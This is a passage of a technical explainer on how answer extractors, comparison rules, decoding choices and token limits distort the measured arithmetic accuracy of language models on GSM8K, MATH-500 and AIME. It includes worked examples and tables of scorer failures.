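# How answer extraction, decoding and token limits distort measured arithmetic in language models

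## How does a model's written answer become a score?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers an arithmetic question with a passage, often several lines of working with a number near the end. Researchers measure how well a model calculates by giving it hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers and reporting its accuracy, the percentage it gets right. Marking so many replies by hand is slow, so a second program usually picks a number out of each reply, compares it with the stored answer (the reference answer) and counts the matches.

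Accuracy therefore depends on the model, the conditions under which it wrote, and how its answer was marked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a handbook for engineers, presents the process as a chain from prompt to generated text, extractor, normalized answer and score. Three decisions in this chain matter most for arithmetic: how the program finds and compares the answer, how the software chooses each next piece of text, and how much the model may write. Each can change the same model's score by anything from a fraction of a point to tens of points. Most controlled experiments on these effects use small models with downloadable weights, so their results measure the effects under particular settings and provide little evidence about how well the best current systems perform.

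### One problem, from prompt to score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical school problem. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in all? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72.

The evaluator first turns the question into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. They can send the question alone, put worked examples before it, or add instructions about the form of the response. In *AIME*, a leaderboard that the evaluation company Vals AI based on a school mathematics competition, every prompt begins "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`". `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula, gives the marking program a fixed place to find the answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study of long addition, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) told the models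 to write just the answer.

Whether a model writes out its working can greatly affect its score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to write full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. They varied the training, not the prompt. A model computes each new piece of text from everything before it, so once it has written an intermediate result such as 24, it can use that result in the next step.

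Language models process text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. Bie and colleagues explain that GPT-5's software splits a long number from the left into groups of three digits, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token. The answer 72 is therefore one token for GPT-5 and two for Gemma 3. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

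The evaluator usually chooses the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest computed probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after the temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. Suppose that after "48 + 24 =" a model gives 72 a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding then produces 72 every time, while sampling from those probabilities produces something else about one time in ten. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature zero for a single attempt and 0.7 when they wanted a hundred different ones. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used 0.5 throughout. The makers of some reasoning models (models trained to write a long working-out before the final answer) fix the temperature themselves, so the evaluator can't change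 it.

A reply normally ends when the model produces a special token that means "end". It can also end because the engine meets a stop string, which is text the evaluator has chosen as a signal to halt, or because the reply reaches the token limit, the largest number of new tokens the evaluator allows. The limit can cut a reply off partway through the working, which is called truncation. Natalia's solution, for example, might stop after the 24. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, allowed 10,240 tokens for each response to a mathematics problem, which is far more than Natalia's problem requires but may not be enough for a hard competition question.

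An extractor, which is a rule or program, then selects one piece of the reply as the final answer, meaning the number that a careful human reader would take as the model's result. If the reply closes with "Natalia sold 72 clips altogether", an extractor that takes the last number returns 72, and one that searches only inside `\boxed{}` returns nothing. The choice of extractor can affect the score more than most differences between models do. Verma scored one saved set of responses with three extractors and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%.

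A comparison rule then decides whether the extracted text matches the reference. The rule may require identical characters, in which case "72.00" fails against "72", or it may compare values. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on decoding, uses both methods for competition problems. It first compares the strings and, if they differ, converts both to decimal numbers and accepts a very small difference. The extractor and the comparison rule together make up the scorer.

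The last step is to average the results over the test set. With one attempt per problem, the average is plain accuracy. With several, the evaluator can report the average accuracy of one attempt (pass@1), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right (pass@k), or the accuracy of the most common answer (majority vote). Liu and colleagues give the formula for independent attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *a* on each attempt solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. If *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the model's result on that problem can correctly be reported as 50% (pass@1) or 94% (pass@4).

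### The test sets

GSM8K is the usual source of word problems like Natalia's. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had people write about 8,500 of them, each with two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and set aside 1,319 for testing. *Skywork-Math* (2024) points out that the answers are fairly easy to extract because they are whole numbers.

MATH is harder both to solve and to mark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced its 12,500 high school competition problems, which cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty and include 5,000 for testing. An answer may be a fraction, a root or a pair of coordinates, and *Skywork-Math* reports that evaluation programs with different extraction rules disagreed by up to 5% on MATH. Many evaluators now use MATH-500, a smaller version from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which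 moved 4,500 of the test problems into its training data and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation.

The Vals AI leaderboard tests models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and the organizers set two papers a year. With 30 problems, one answer changes a year's score by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500 and less than 0.1 on GSM8K. Vals AI therefore ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 papers and averaged the results.

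All of these require reading, planning or algebra as well as calculation. Tests of bare sums and products remove those other demands. Bie and colleagues generated 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Liu and colleagues used additions and multiplications of 1 to 10 digits in base 7 and base 10, with 50 problems for each combination and 32 attempts at each problem.

The best models now solve nearly all of the word problems and competition questions. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, ran three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 on GSM8K and found only 35 problems, about 2.7% of the test set, that none of them solved. By April 2026 the top score on Vals AI's AIME leaderboard was 98.13%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

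Results on bare calculation are more mixed. Bie and colleagues found that the accuracy of three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer. The developer sanand0 ran an informal test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025, updated June 2026), in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each multiplied seven pairs of numbers five times. All three got 35 out of 35, but the longest numbers had nine digits, far short of a hundred.

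Independent testing firms can report different scores for the same model, even on a saturated test. Vals AI's *MATH 500* gives OpenAI's o3 94.60% and GPT-5 96.00%, while Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives o3 99.2% and GPT-5, at its "high" setting, 99.4%. The error rate for o3 is therefore nearly seven times higher in the first (5.4%) than in the second (0.8%). The prompt, the scorer, the reasoning settings and chance could all contribute, and the published scores alone are not enough to tell how much each does.

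### What a low score may reflect

The simplest reason a model's answer is marked wrong is that its arithmetic is wrong. Vals AI shows one such response to a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 12. The model correctly reduced the problem to 3 plus a sum of three squares and wrote the squares as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but it gave their total as about 8 instead of about 9. It then boxed 11, which the scorer rightly marked wrong.

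When only the final answer is scored, the working doesn't affect the result. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that works its way to 5 flowers but ends with "Final Answer: 6". A reader would take 6 as the answer given, so a scorer should check 6. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and these are also scored by their final answer and count as correct.

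A low score may also come from scorer false negatives, which are right final answers marked wrong. Bie and colleagues publish examples of how their scorer treats replies when the true sum is 1234. It removes commas, so "1,234" passes, but "1 234", with a space as the thousands separator, fails. The scorer can also produce false positives, which are wrong final answers marked right, because it accepts a reply if any number in it matches. For example, it accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999". Bie and colleagues describe this rule as lenient. It probably does little harm for long sums, because a model is unlikely to write the right 50-digit number by accident.

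Some replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to eight tokens per GSM8K problem, every reply hit the limit and accuracy was 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 93.18%.

A percentage alone doesn't show which of these happened, and evaluators count them differently. Verma left truncated replies in the total, where they mostly count as wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes them before computing anything, along with records that have no readable reference answer or that ended in a software error. In total, it excludes 1,682 of 63,876 records (2.6%), so its results describe only finished replies. That is reasonable, but if harder problems draw longer replies, the exclusion also removes some of the hardest problems.

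Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In sanand0's first run, JavaScript had rounded the reference answer to the largest product, so a model that got every digit right could have been marked wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. They put the share of faulty questions in GSM8K at 5%, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had estimated less than 2%. In a subset of 300 questions, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one, a fault rate of 9%.

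### How many of the errors belong to the scorer?

A simple formula shows how scorer errors enter the result. Let *A* be the true accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's final answer is right. Let *n* be the false negative rate, the share of right answers that the scorer marks wrong, and *p* the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Then

observed accuracy = *A*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *A*)*p*.

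The first term counts right answers that the scorer marks correct, and the second counts wrong answers that it marks correct. *A* depends on the prompt, decoding rule and token limit as well as the model. A reply cut off before it gives an answer lowers *A* itself, so the formula corrects only for scoring errors.

Take a model with a true accuracy of 97%, a scorer that misses 2% of right answers, and no false positives. The observed accuracy is 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.06%. The report shows 4.94% errors, of which 3 points are real and 1.94 are the scorer's, or about 39% of the total. On GSM8K that means about 65 problems marked wrong, some 26 of which the model had solved. The same scorer looks quite different beside weaker and stronger models:

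| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Apparent errors | Scorer's share of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.00% | 51.00% | 2% |
| 80% | 78.40% | 21.60% | 7% |
| 90% | 88.20% | 11.80% | 15% |
| 97% | 95.06% | 4.94% | 39% |
| 99% | 97.02% | 2.98% | 66% |

False negatives thus matter more as models improve, even if the scorer gets no worse. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' small model solved 20.6% of GSM8K. A 2% false negative rate would have lowered its score by 0.4 points, too little to notice beside 79 points of real failure. Once true accuracy passes about 98%, the same rate accounts for most of the apparent errors, and a perfect model would still score only 98%. False positives, by contrast, mainly inflate weak models' scores. At *p* = 0.02, they add 1.6 points to a model at 20.6% and 0.06 points to one at 97%.

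If *n* and *p* are the same for every model, the scorer shrinks all the gaps between models by the same factor and doesn't change their order, provided it errs on fewer than half the answers. But models write their answers differently, and a scorer may mark one model's answers more accurately than another's. If the scorer marks 3% of a model's right answers wrong, a model with 97% true accuracy scores 94.1%, below a model with 95% true accuracy whose right answers are all marked right.

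## How does a program pick out the wrong number?

An extractor searches a model's output for a marker, a phrase or a position where final answers usually appear, and returns the number it finds there. It doesn't follow the solution, so if the model puts its answer somewhere else, or puts another number in the expected place, the extractor returns nothing or the wrong number.

### The common rules

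Most extractors use regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns that match strings of characters. A common pattern for GSM8K relies on the test set's own format, in which every human-written solution ends with four hash signs and the answer, as in `#### 72`. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, searches for this ending with the pattern

`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

This pattern matches four hash signs, a space, an optional minus sign and then one or more digits, full stops or commas. The round brackets enclose the part that the program keeps. If there are several matches, XTuner takes the last. Oumi, another training toolkit, uses the same pattern in code that its developers adapted from a third toolkit, verl. *LLM Benchmarking Frameworks and their limitations* (Unger, 2026) gives it as the "strict" rule of EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program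 for running test sets. Any weakness in this pattern therefore affects several projects.

The hash rule works only if the model knows the format. Unger ran 50 GSM8K questions through the harness on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral 2 123B. With one worked example before each question, they scored 28% and 88% under the strict rule. Without the example, both scored 0% because nothing in the prompt had shown them the hash signs. A more flexible rule gave 30% and 42% on the runs without an example. XTuner's developers accept this side effect, noting in a comment that the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model". That may be useful in training, but it makes the score a misleading measure of arithmetic.

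The last-number rule needs no marker. XTuner's version drops the hash signs from the pattern, keeps the rest, and takes the last match that isn't a lone full stop. The rule fails if a different number follows the answer. Because the pattern allows commas, a comma on its own also counts as a match. Given "The profit is 515 dollars, as required.", the code skips the full stop and returns the comma. *answer extraction*, a script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses a stricter pattern, `-?\d+\.?\d*`, which matches digits that may be followed by a decimal point and more digits. This pattern ignores stray commas, but it splits 1,200 into 1 and 200, so the script returns 200.

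Another rule takes the number after "the answer is", a phrase models often write without being told to. The wording has to match exactly, so a program that searches for "The answer is", with a capital T, misses "So the answer is 515". Some programs search for "he answer is", without the first letter, to catch both forms.

The last common rule returns everything inside `\boxed{}`, not only digits, so it suits the fractions and roots in MATH. Finding where the box ends is difficult. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the first closing brace belongs to the fraction, so a pattern that stops there returns `\frac{1}`. More careful code counts opening and closing braces until they balance. EvalScope, another evaluation program, also reads answers to the simpler problems in GSM8K from `\boxed{}`, so two programs can run the same questions and look for the answers in different places.

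### What happens when the first rule finds nothing

Many programs try several rules in a fixed order. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, searched GSM8K responses for the hash signs, then for a box, then for "the answer is", and took the last number if none of these appeared. They recorded which rule supplied the answer for three small open models. Each model wrote 64 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems. They prompted all three models to finish with the hash signs and the answer.

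| Model | `####` | Box | "The answer is" | Last number | Accuracy, all rules | Accuracy, `####` only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 99.9% | <0.1% | – | <0.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 14.7% | – | 0.4% | 90.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | <0.1% | 22.0% | 76.3% | 78.0% | 1.2% |

The last column is the product of two published figures, the share of responses with the hash signs and the accuracy on those responses. Qwen leads Tülu by 4.5 points with all four rules. Scoring the same responses with the hash rule alone puts Tülu 9 points ahead and makes Llama appear unable to do arithmetic at all.

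Fallback rules recover most of Llama's answers, but they also make its score depend on a guess about where the answer appears. Llama's responses were scored correct 83.4% of the time when the number came from the phrase "the answer is" and 76.5% when it came from the last-number rule. The second group could contain harder problems, or the rule could sometimes have taken the wrong number, and these percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

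For MATH, Qian and He accepted only boxed answers, which were missing from 27.7% of Llama's responses and 2.6% of Qwen's. In a separate experiment on 500 of the problems, they added "Final answer:" and an opened box after the model's reasoning, so that the model only had to fill in the box. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, about 1% of Llama's responses then had no readable answer. Some of the missing boxes were probably due to responses running out of tokens, and others to the model finishing but ignoring the instruction to box its answer. A missing box therefore doesn't show that the model's calculation was wrong.

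The order of the rules matters as well. A student on a DeepLearning.AI course reported an example in the forum post *Problem in extract_final_answer for Module 3 excersise*. In the problem, a woman sells her ducks' eggs, and the model had to work out how much she makes. It wrote "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" for the number of eggs left to sell and ended with the correct answer, $18, but the course's extractor returned 9. The extractor looked first for "The answer is", then for a number after an equals sign, and then for a number at the end of the text. It stopped when it matched the equals sign in the working, so it never reached the rule that would have found 18.

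A long list of fallbacks can also make extraction mistakes hard to detect. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) sorted responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures (the program found no usable answer) and hard failures such as timeouts. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored only 2.5% on 644 eighth-grade problems. Because extraction failures were rare, they attributed its low scores to wrong answers, though they warned that the prompt format might have played a part. That warning deserves more weight than the low count of extraction failures, because their fallbacks included a search for numerical values, which will nearly always find something. When the program picks the wrong number from a correct response, it records a wrong answer, not an extraction failure. Phi-3 also scored 28.9% on calculus, more than ten times its eighth-grade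 result, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone.

XTuner also searches only the last 300 characters of a response. Its developers give two reasons in a code comment: regexes can be slow on very long strings, and the final answer usually comes at the end. They call 300 characters a safe approximation to 300 tokens, but an English token is usually several characters long, so the window holds far fewer than 300 tokens. If a model writes `#### 515` and then explains its method for another 300 characters, the marker falls outside the window and the response scores zero.

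### One response under every rule

Suppose a stallholder sells 48 items at 12.50 dollars each over three days and spends 85 dollars on supplies. The question asks for the profit, the reference answer is 515, and a model responds:

> 48 × 12.50 = 600. 600 - 85 = 515. The profit is $515.00 for the 3 days.

A human reader would immediately mark this response right. Suppose a second model answers the same question with "The answer is 500, not 515". Its final answer is 500, which is wrong. The table shows how each rule handles the two responses if the scorer compares the results as numbers.

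| Rule | First response (right) | Second response (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Number after `####` | Finds nothing, marks wrong | Finds nothing, marks wrong |
| Last number | Returns 3, marks wrong | Returns 515, marks right |
| Number after "the answer is" | Finds nothing, marks wrong | Returns 500, marks wrong |
| Contents of `\boxed{}` | Finds nothing, marks wrong | Finds nothing, marks wrong |
| Qian and He's four rules in order | Returns 3, marks wrong | Returns 500, marks wrong |
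| Number after the last equals sign | Returns 515, marks right | Finds nothing, marks wrong |
| Any number that matches the reference | Finds 515, marks right | Finds 515, marks right |

The last-number rule produces a false negative on the first response, because the model gives its answer and then mentions the length of the period, and a false positive on the second, because the model mentions the number it rejects. Trying the other three rules before it corrects only the second verdict, because the first response contains no marker, box or set phrase.

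Only the equals-sign rule scores both correctly, and it does so by luck. The same kind of rule returned 9 for the duck eggs, and it would have failed here too if the model had ended with a check such as "515 + 85 = 600". The any-number rule, which Bie and colleagues used for long sums, is much riskier for word problems, where the reference answer may be a small number that also appears in the question.

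### Kinds of extraction failure

Extractors fail in a limited number of ways. Each example below is the end of a response that a human would mark correct. "Hash rule" means XTuner's version of that rule, and "last number" means taking the last match of the pattern `-?\d+\.?\d*`.

| Cause | End of the response | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands separator | `The total is 1,200` | Last number | 200 |
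| Decimal point or full stop | `#### 515.` | Hash rule | `515.`, with the full stop |
| Minus sign | `The balance is -$85` | Last number | 85 |
| Currency | `#### $515` | Hash rule | Nothing |
| Unit | `The area is 12 m^2` | Last number | 2 |
| Percentage | `The chance is 0.25, or 25%` | Last number | 25 |
| Restated quantity | `The profit is $515 for the 3 days` | Last number | 3 |
| Several boxes | `The roots are \boxed{2} and \boxed{3}` | Last box | 3 |
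| Text after the answer | `#### 515`, then 300 characters of comment | Hash rule | Nothing |

Better patterns can fix many of the failures that involve separators, signs and symbols, but the fixes need testing. XTuner's code removes dollar signs from the text it has captured, but its pattern can't capture a dollar sign, so `#### $515` still fails. The last-number pattern can also wrongly add or drop a minus sign. If a model writes "600-85" without spaces, the pattern reads 600 and then −85. If the model writes −5 with a typographic minus sign instead of a hyphen, the pattern returns 5.

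Restated quantities, extra boxes and later text are harder to handle because the extractor returns a well-formed number, but the wrong one. Refining the pattern for what counts as a number won't help, because 3 and 515 are both valid numbers. The program needs some information about each number's role in the response, and a regex can infer that only from the neighbouring characters.

A correctly extracted number can still be marked wrong when it is compared with the expected answer. In the forum post *Output returned by model is set to float, but compared to ints*, the scorer converted 109 to 109.0, then marked it wrong because it didn't match 109.

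Text after the answer can cause serious extraction errors, because a model that has seen worked examples may continue the pattern and invent a new question. The *answer extraction* script therefore discards everything from the first "Q: " onwards. Other evaluators use stop strings to end the response before the extra text appears. *math data model*, a file of research code on GitHub, is stricter and accepts a marked number only if the model ends its response immediately afterwards.

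Unger's results may show what happens when such protection fails. With the harness's default prompt and one worked example, Devstral scored 88% under the strict rule and 90% under the flexible rule. When Unger changed the template around each question, the strict score stayed between 76% and 90%, but the flexible score fell to 6–8% with three of the four alternative templates in his main results. He reviewed the responses by hand and found that whenever the flexible score was lower, the extraction appeared to be at fault. With 50 questions per run, small differences mean little, but chance can't explain a fall from 90% to 6%.

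The cause is less certain. Unger describes the flexible rule as taking the first number in the response. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% score, because a worked solution usually begins with a figure from the question. If the rule takes the last number, as XTuner's does, the new templates may simply have led the model to keep writing after its answer.

Sometimes a scorer can't handle a model's output format. Verma had to discard accuracy results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the scorer didn't match the special layout of the model's responses.

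### Three scores for one set of responses

Verma isolates the effect of the extractor by scoring the same saved responses with three different extractors. Qwen3-8B generated the responses for the full GSM8K test set, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens.

| Rule | Responses marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Set phrase or equals sign, otherwise last number | 720 | 54.59% |

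The hash rule marked 33 fewer responses right than the last-number rule. Verma inspected the responses and found that some continued after the marker or gave a later final value, which the last-number rule recovered. Because 33 is a net difference, the hash rule may have done better on some responses and worse on more of them.

The third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals-sign pattern, and took the last number only if all of these failed. It often selected a step in the working, the same fault that turned 18 into 9 in the course exercise. Its result can differ from the last-number rule's only when one of these patterns matches. The patterns were presumably meant to make the extractor more precise, but they lowered the score by 35.78 points. In at least 472 responses, more than a third of the test set, a pattern match must therefore have replaced a last number that would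 have been marked right.

The experiment can't show which rule is the most accurate, because Verma doesn't report a full set of human judgments and the number of responses with a right final answer is unknown. The 1,192 may include false positives and leave out correct responses. The ranking of the rules also may not apply to other models. Tülu followed the hash format in 99.9% of its responses and Llama in 1.6%, so the difference between the hash rule and the last-number rule could be close to zero for one model and very large for another. Verma didn't test a scorer that recognizes equivalent answers, or compare models before and after instruction training. The book describes the three rules in words but doesn't include the code or the responses, so others can't repeat the comparison exactly.

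The book also gives different scores in different chapters. Its second chapter, which reports this experiment, gives the hash rule's score as 87.87%, or 1,159 right answers. The first chapter gives a "strict" accuracy of 92.04%, or 1,214 right answers, for the same model, test set, engine version, decoding rule and 512-token limit. The fifth chapter gives 91.96%, one right answer fewer than the first. Verma doesn't explain why the second chapter's figure is 55 problems lower than the first's.

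The strict score differs by 4.17 points between two chapters that report the same settings. Ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely cause, since Verma found elsewhere that repeating a run on unchanged software altered the text of fewer than 1% of responses. The chapters may have used different prompts or different versions of the strict rule. Whatever the cause, the 35.78-point spread still holds, because all three extractors read the same text. The last-number rule's 2.5-point advantage over the hash rule is less informative, because it is smaller than the difference between the chapters.

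## When do two written answers count as the same number?

A model that writes 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 has solved the problem, but the two strings share no characters. The score therefore depends on the comparison rule, even when the extractor returns the right text. Scorers use four main rules, ranging from matching characters to doing algebra, and each leads to different errors.

### Four comparison rules

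The strictest rule, string equality, requires identical characters, so 72.00 does not match 72. It hardly ever accepts a wrong number, so it can work well when the answers are simple and the format is fixed. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training language models, rejects it for MATH because the same answer can be written many ways in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for mathematics, and an exact match would miss most of them.

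A more forgiving scorer cleans up both strings before comparing them. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a test set of hard competition problems, removes the box, expands shorthand such as `\frac12` to `\frac{1}{2}`, strips words like "dollars", collapses spaces and deletes thousands separators. With this clean-up, "1,200 dollars" matches 1200, but 0.5 still doesn't match 1/2. The result depends on which variations the developer thought of. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based scorers can reject, such as `f(x)=2x` where the reference has an extra space, and an interval ending in ∞ where the reference has +∞. Clean-up can also make different answers match. Deleting every comma turns the pair 1,2 into 12, and stripping all units makes 10 cm match 10 m.

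Numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts a small difference, called the tolerance. It accepts 0.5 for 1/2, and it can accept 0.333333 for 1/3. An absolute tolerance *t* is a fixed amount, while a relative tolerance *r* grows with the numbers. An answer *a* passes against a reference *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *t* (absolute), or |*a* − *b*| ≤ *r* × |*b*| (relative).

A relative tolerance can accept a wrong whole number if the number is large enough. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four scoring programs answers that were off by one. Three rejected them all. The fourth, which used a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, rejected all 1,081 answers whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. This tolerance allows an error of 1 at 10,000 and an error of 100 at a million. Testing the program only on small numbers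 would not reveal this problem.

Developers choose very different tolerances. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another scorer, gives a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹, so an answer that is off by one would pass only if it is about a billion or larger. That is safe for most word problems but not for long sums, where a 50-digit answer with only its first ten digits right would pass. A small absolute tolerance doesn't solve this if the program first converts the answers to ordinary floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits. The same limitation made one of sanand0's reference answers wrong. Long whole numbers need to be compared exactly, digit by digit.

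Symbolic comparison treats the answers as formulas. The program usually uses SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra, to subtract one formula from the other and simplify the difference. It accepts the answer if the result is 0. For example, √8 − 2√2 simplifies to 0, so 2√2 is accepted when the reference answer is √8.

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) warns that SymPy may reject equivalent expressions because it can't always find the simplification. SymPy can also misread notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy failed to match −4*n*i with −4i*n*, and attributes this to both the order of the letters and the upright i in the reference. Order alone shouldn't affect an algebra program's result, so the typeface is the more likely cause. Some expressions also take too long to simplify. *Entropy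 Regularization* stops each check after five seconds, and *Putnam-AXIOM* counts any timeout or unreadable formula as a mismatch.

Symbolic comparison can also be too lenient for arithmetic. If the question is how many clips Natalia sold, "48 + 24" is unfinished, but it passes because it equals 72. COBI's *Math Grader*, a published scoring program, guards against this by requiring a whole-number answer whenever the reference is a whole number. It also requires fractions in lowest terms, so it rejects 2/4 when the reference is 1/2. That is reasonable if the question asks for a simplified fraction, but otherwise it marks a right answer wrong.

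The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same pairs, assuming that the last two rules also clean up the text and that numerical comparison can parse only decimals and simple fractions.

| Answer | Reference | String equality | Equality after clean-up | Relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1,200 dollars | 1200 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
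| 0.5 | 1/2 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2√2 | √8 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 10,001 | 10,000 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 48 + 24 | 72 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Many scorers run several rules in turn and accept an answer as soon as one rule does. This accepts right answers that a single rule would miss, but it also combines the false positives of all the rules. The program that accepted 10,001 in Xin's test also had a symbolic check, but it made no difference because the numerical rule had already accepted the answer. Even so, rule-based scorers appear to fail mostly by rejecting right answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

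### How Math-Verify compares answers

Math-Verify, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face, combines these rules with its own extractor. The company has used it to rescore its public leaderboard of open models. The library's documentation, *Math-Verify*, describes three steps.

1. **Extraction.** The program searches the response with a list of regexes, starting with the most specific answer formats and ending with the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a SymPy expression, so a stray piece of text that isn't mathematics doesn't end the search.
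2. **Conversion.** The program cleans up the match. It removes units, repairs faulty LaTeX, turns 10% into 0.1 and reduces "x = 1" to 1. It then uses a formal grammar of mathematical notation to build the SymPy expression. `\frac{1}{2}` stops being a string of characters and becomes the number one half.
3. **Comparison.** The program does the same for the reference and runs the cheapest tests first. It checks whether the cleaned strings match, and then whether the expressions have the same structure, as *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* do. For numbers, it compares the values to a set precision and then tries to simplify the difference to zero. It has separate tests for sets, intervals, inequalities and matrices.

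These tests accept several kinds of answer that the Open LLM Leaderboard's previous scorer rejected. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples, including 0.333333 for 1/3, "k = 1" for 1, and two ways of writing the same set.

Swapping the answer and the reference can change the verdict. The interval (1, 2) passes when the reference is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but the inequality fails when the reference is the interval. The developers did this on purpose, because otherwise a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for copying it from the question.

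In a user's bug report, *Some wrong cases*, xiaobanni (2025) ran 18 pairs through an early version of the program. It rejected sec²(*y*) for tan²(*y*) + 1, although the two are equal, because the formulas had no dollar signs around them and the LaTeX patterns match only text inside such markers. The pair passed with dollar signs. The program also accepted 1 for 2½ because it read 2½ as 2 × ½. The maintainer soon fixed the second error.

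The maintainer left another complaint unresolved. Math-Verify rejected 100/3 when the reference was 33.3, and xiaobanni argued that the difference was only rounding. The maintainer considered rounding both numbers to the precision of the shorter one, but 0.1299 would then match 0.1. Math-Verify therefore still rejects some reasonable answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which is built on Math-Verify, rounds to six decimals by default, so 1/3 matches 0.333333 but not 0.333.

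Xin tested Math-Verify more systematically by rewriting reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning and counting how many rewrites it accepted. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX and 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions. A much simpler program that only cleans up and compares strings accepted 95.2%. These rates don't rank the programs fairly, because Xin tested each program only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, and real models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions. Spaces and punctuation, mainly a full stop or line break at the end, caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in the LaTeX setting.

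The version of Math-Verify can also affect the score. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that version 0.4.1 fixed a fault that counted a response as giving both numbers when it boxed 1 and then boxed 2 as a correction. Version 0.8.0 changed the treatment of boxes again. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found differences between versions, and adds that evaluators should put the reference answer inside `\boxed{}` because the parser can otherwise alter it. A description of Math-Verify scoring is therefore incomplete without the version and settings.

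### Extraction and comparison on MATH-500

Zhou (2026), in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, measured how much these choices matter for real responses from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Both models ran in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before the solution. Zhou calls them "base" models, meaning the released versions before any further training by Zhou's team. Each model wrote eight responses to every problem, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

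The prompt asked for a last line of the form "Answer:" followed by the answer. Qwen3's training, however, had taught it to put final answers in `\boxed{}`. Faced with this conflict, the models sometimes used both formats and often used only the box. Zhou then scored the same responses in three ways:

- Scorer A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares strings after clean-up.
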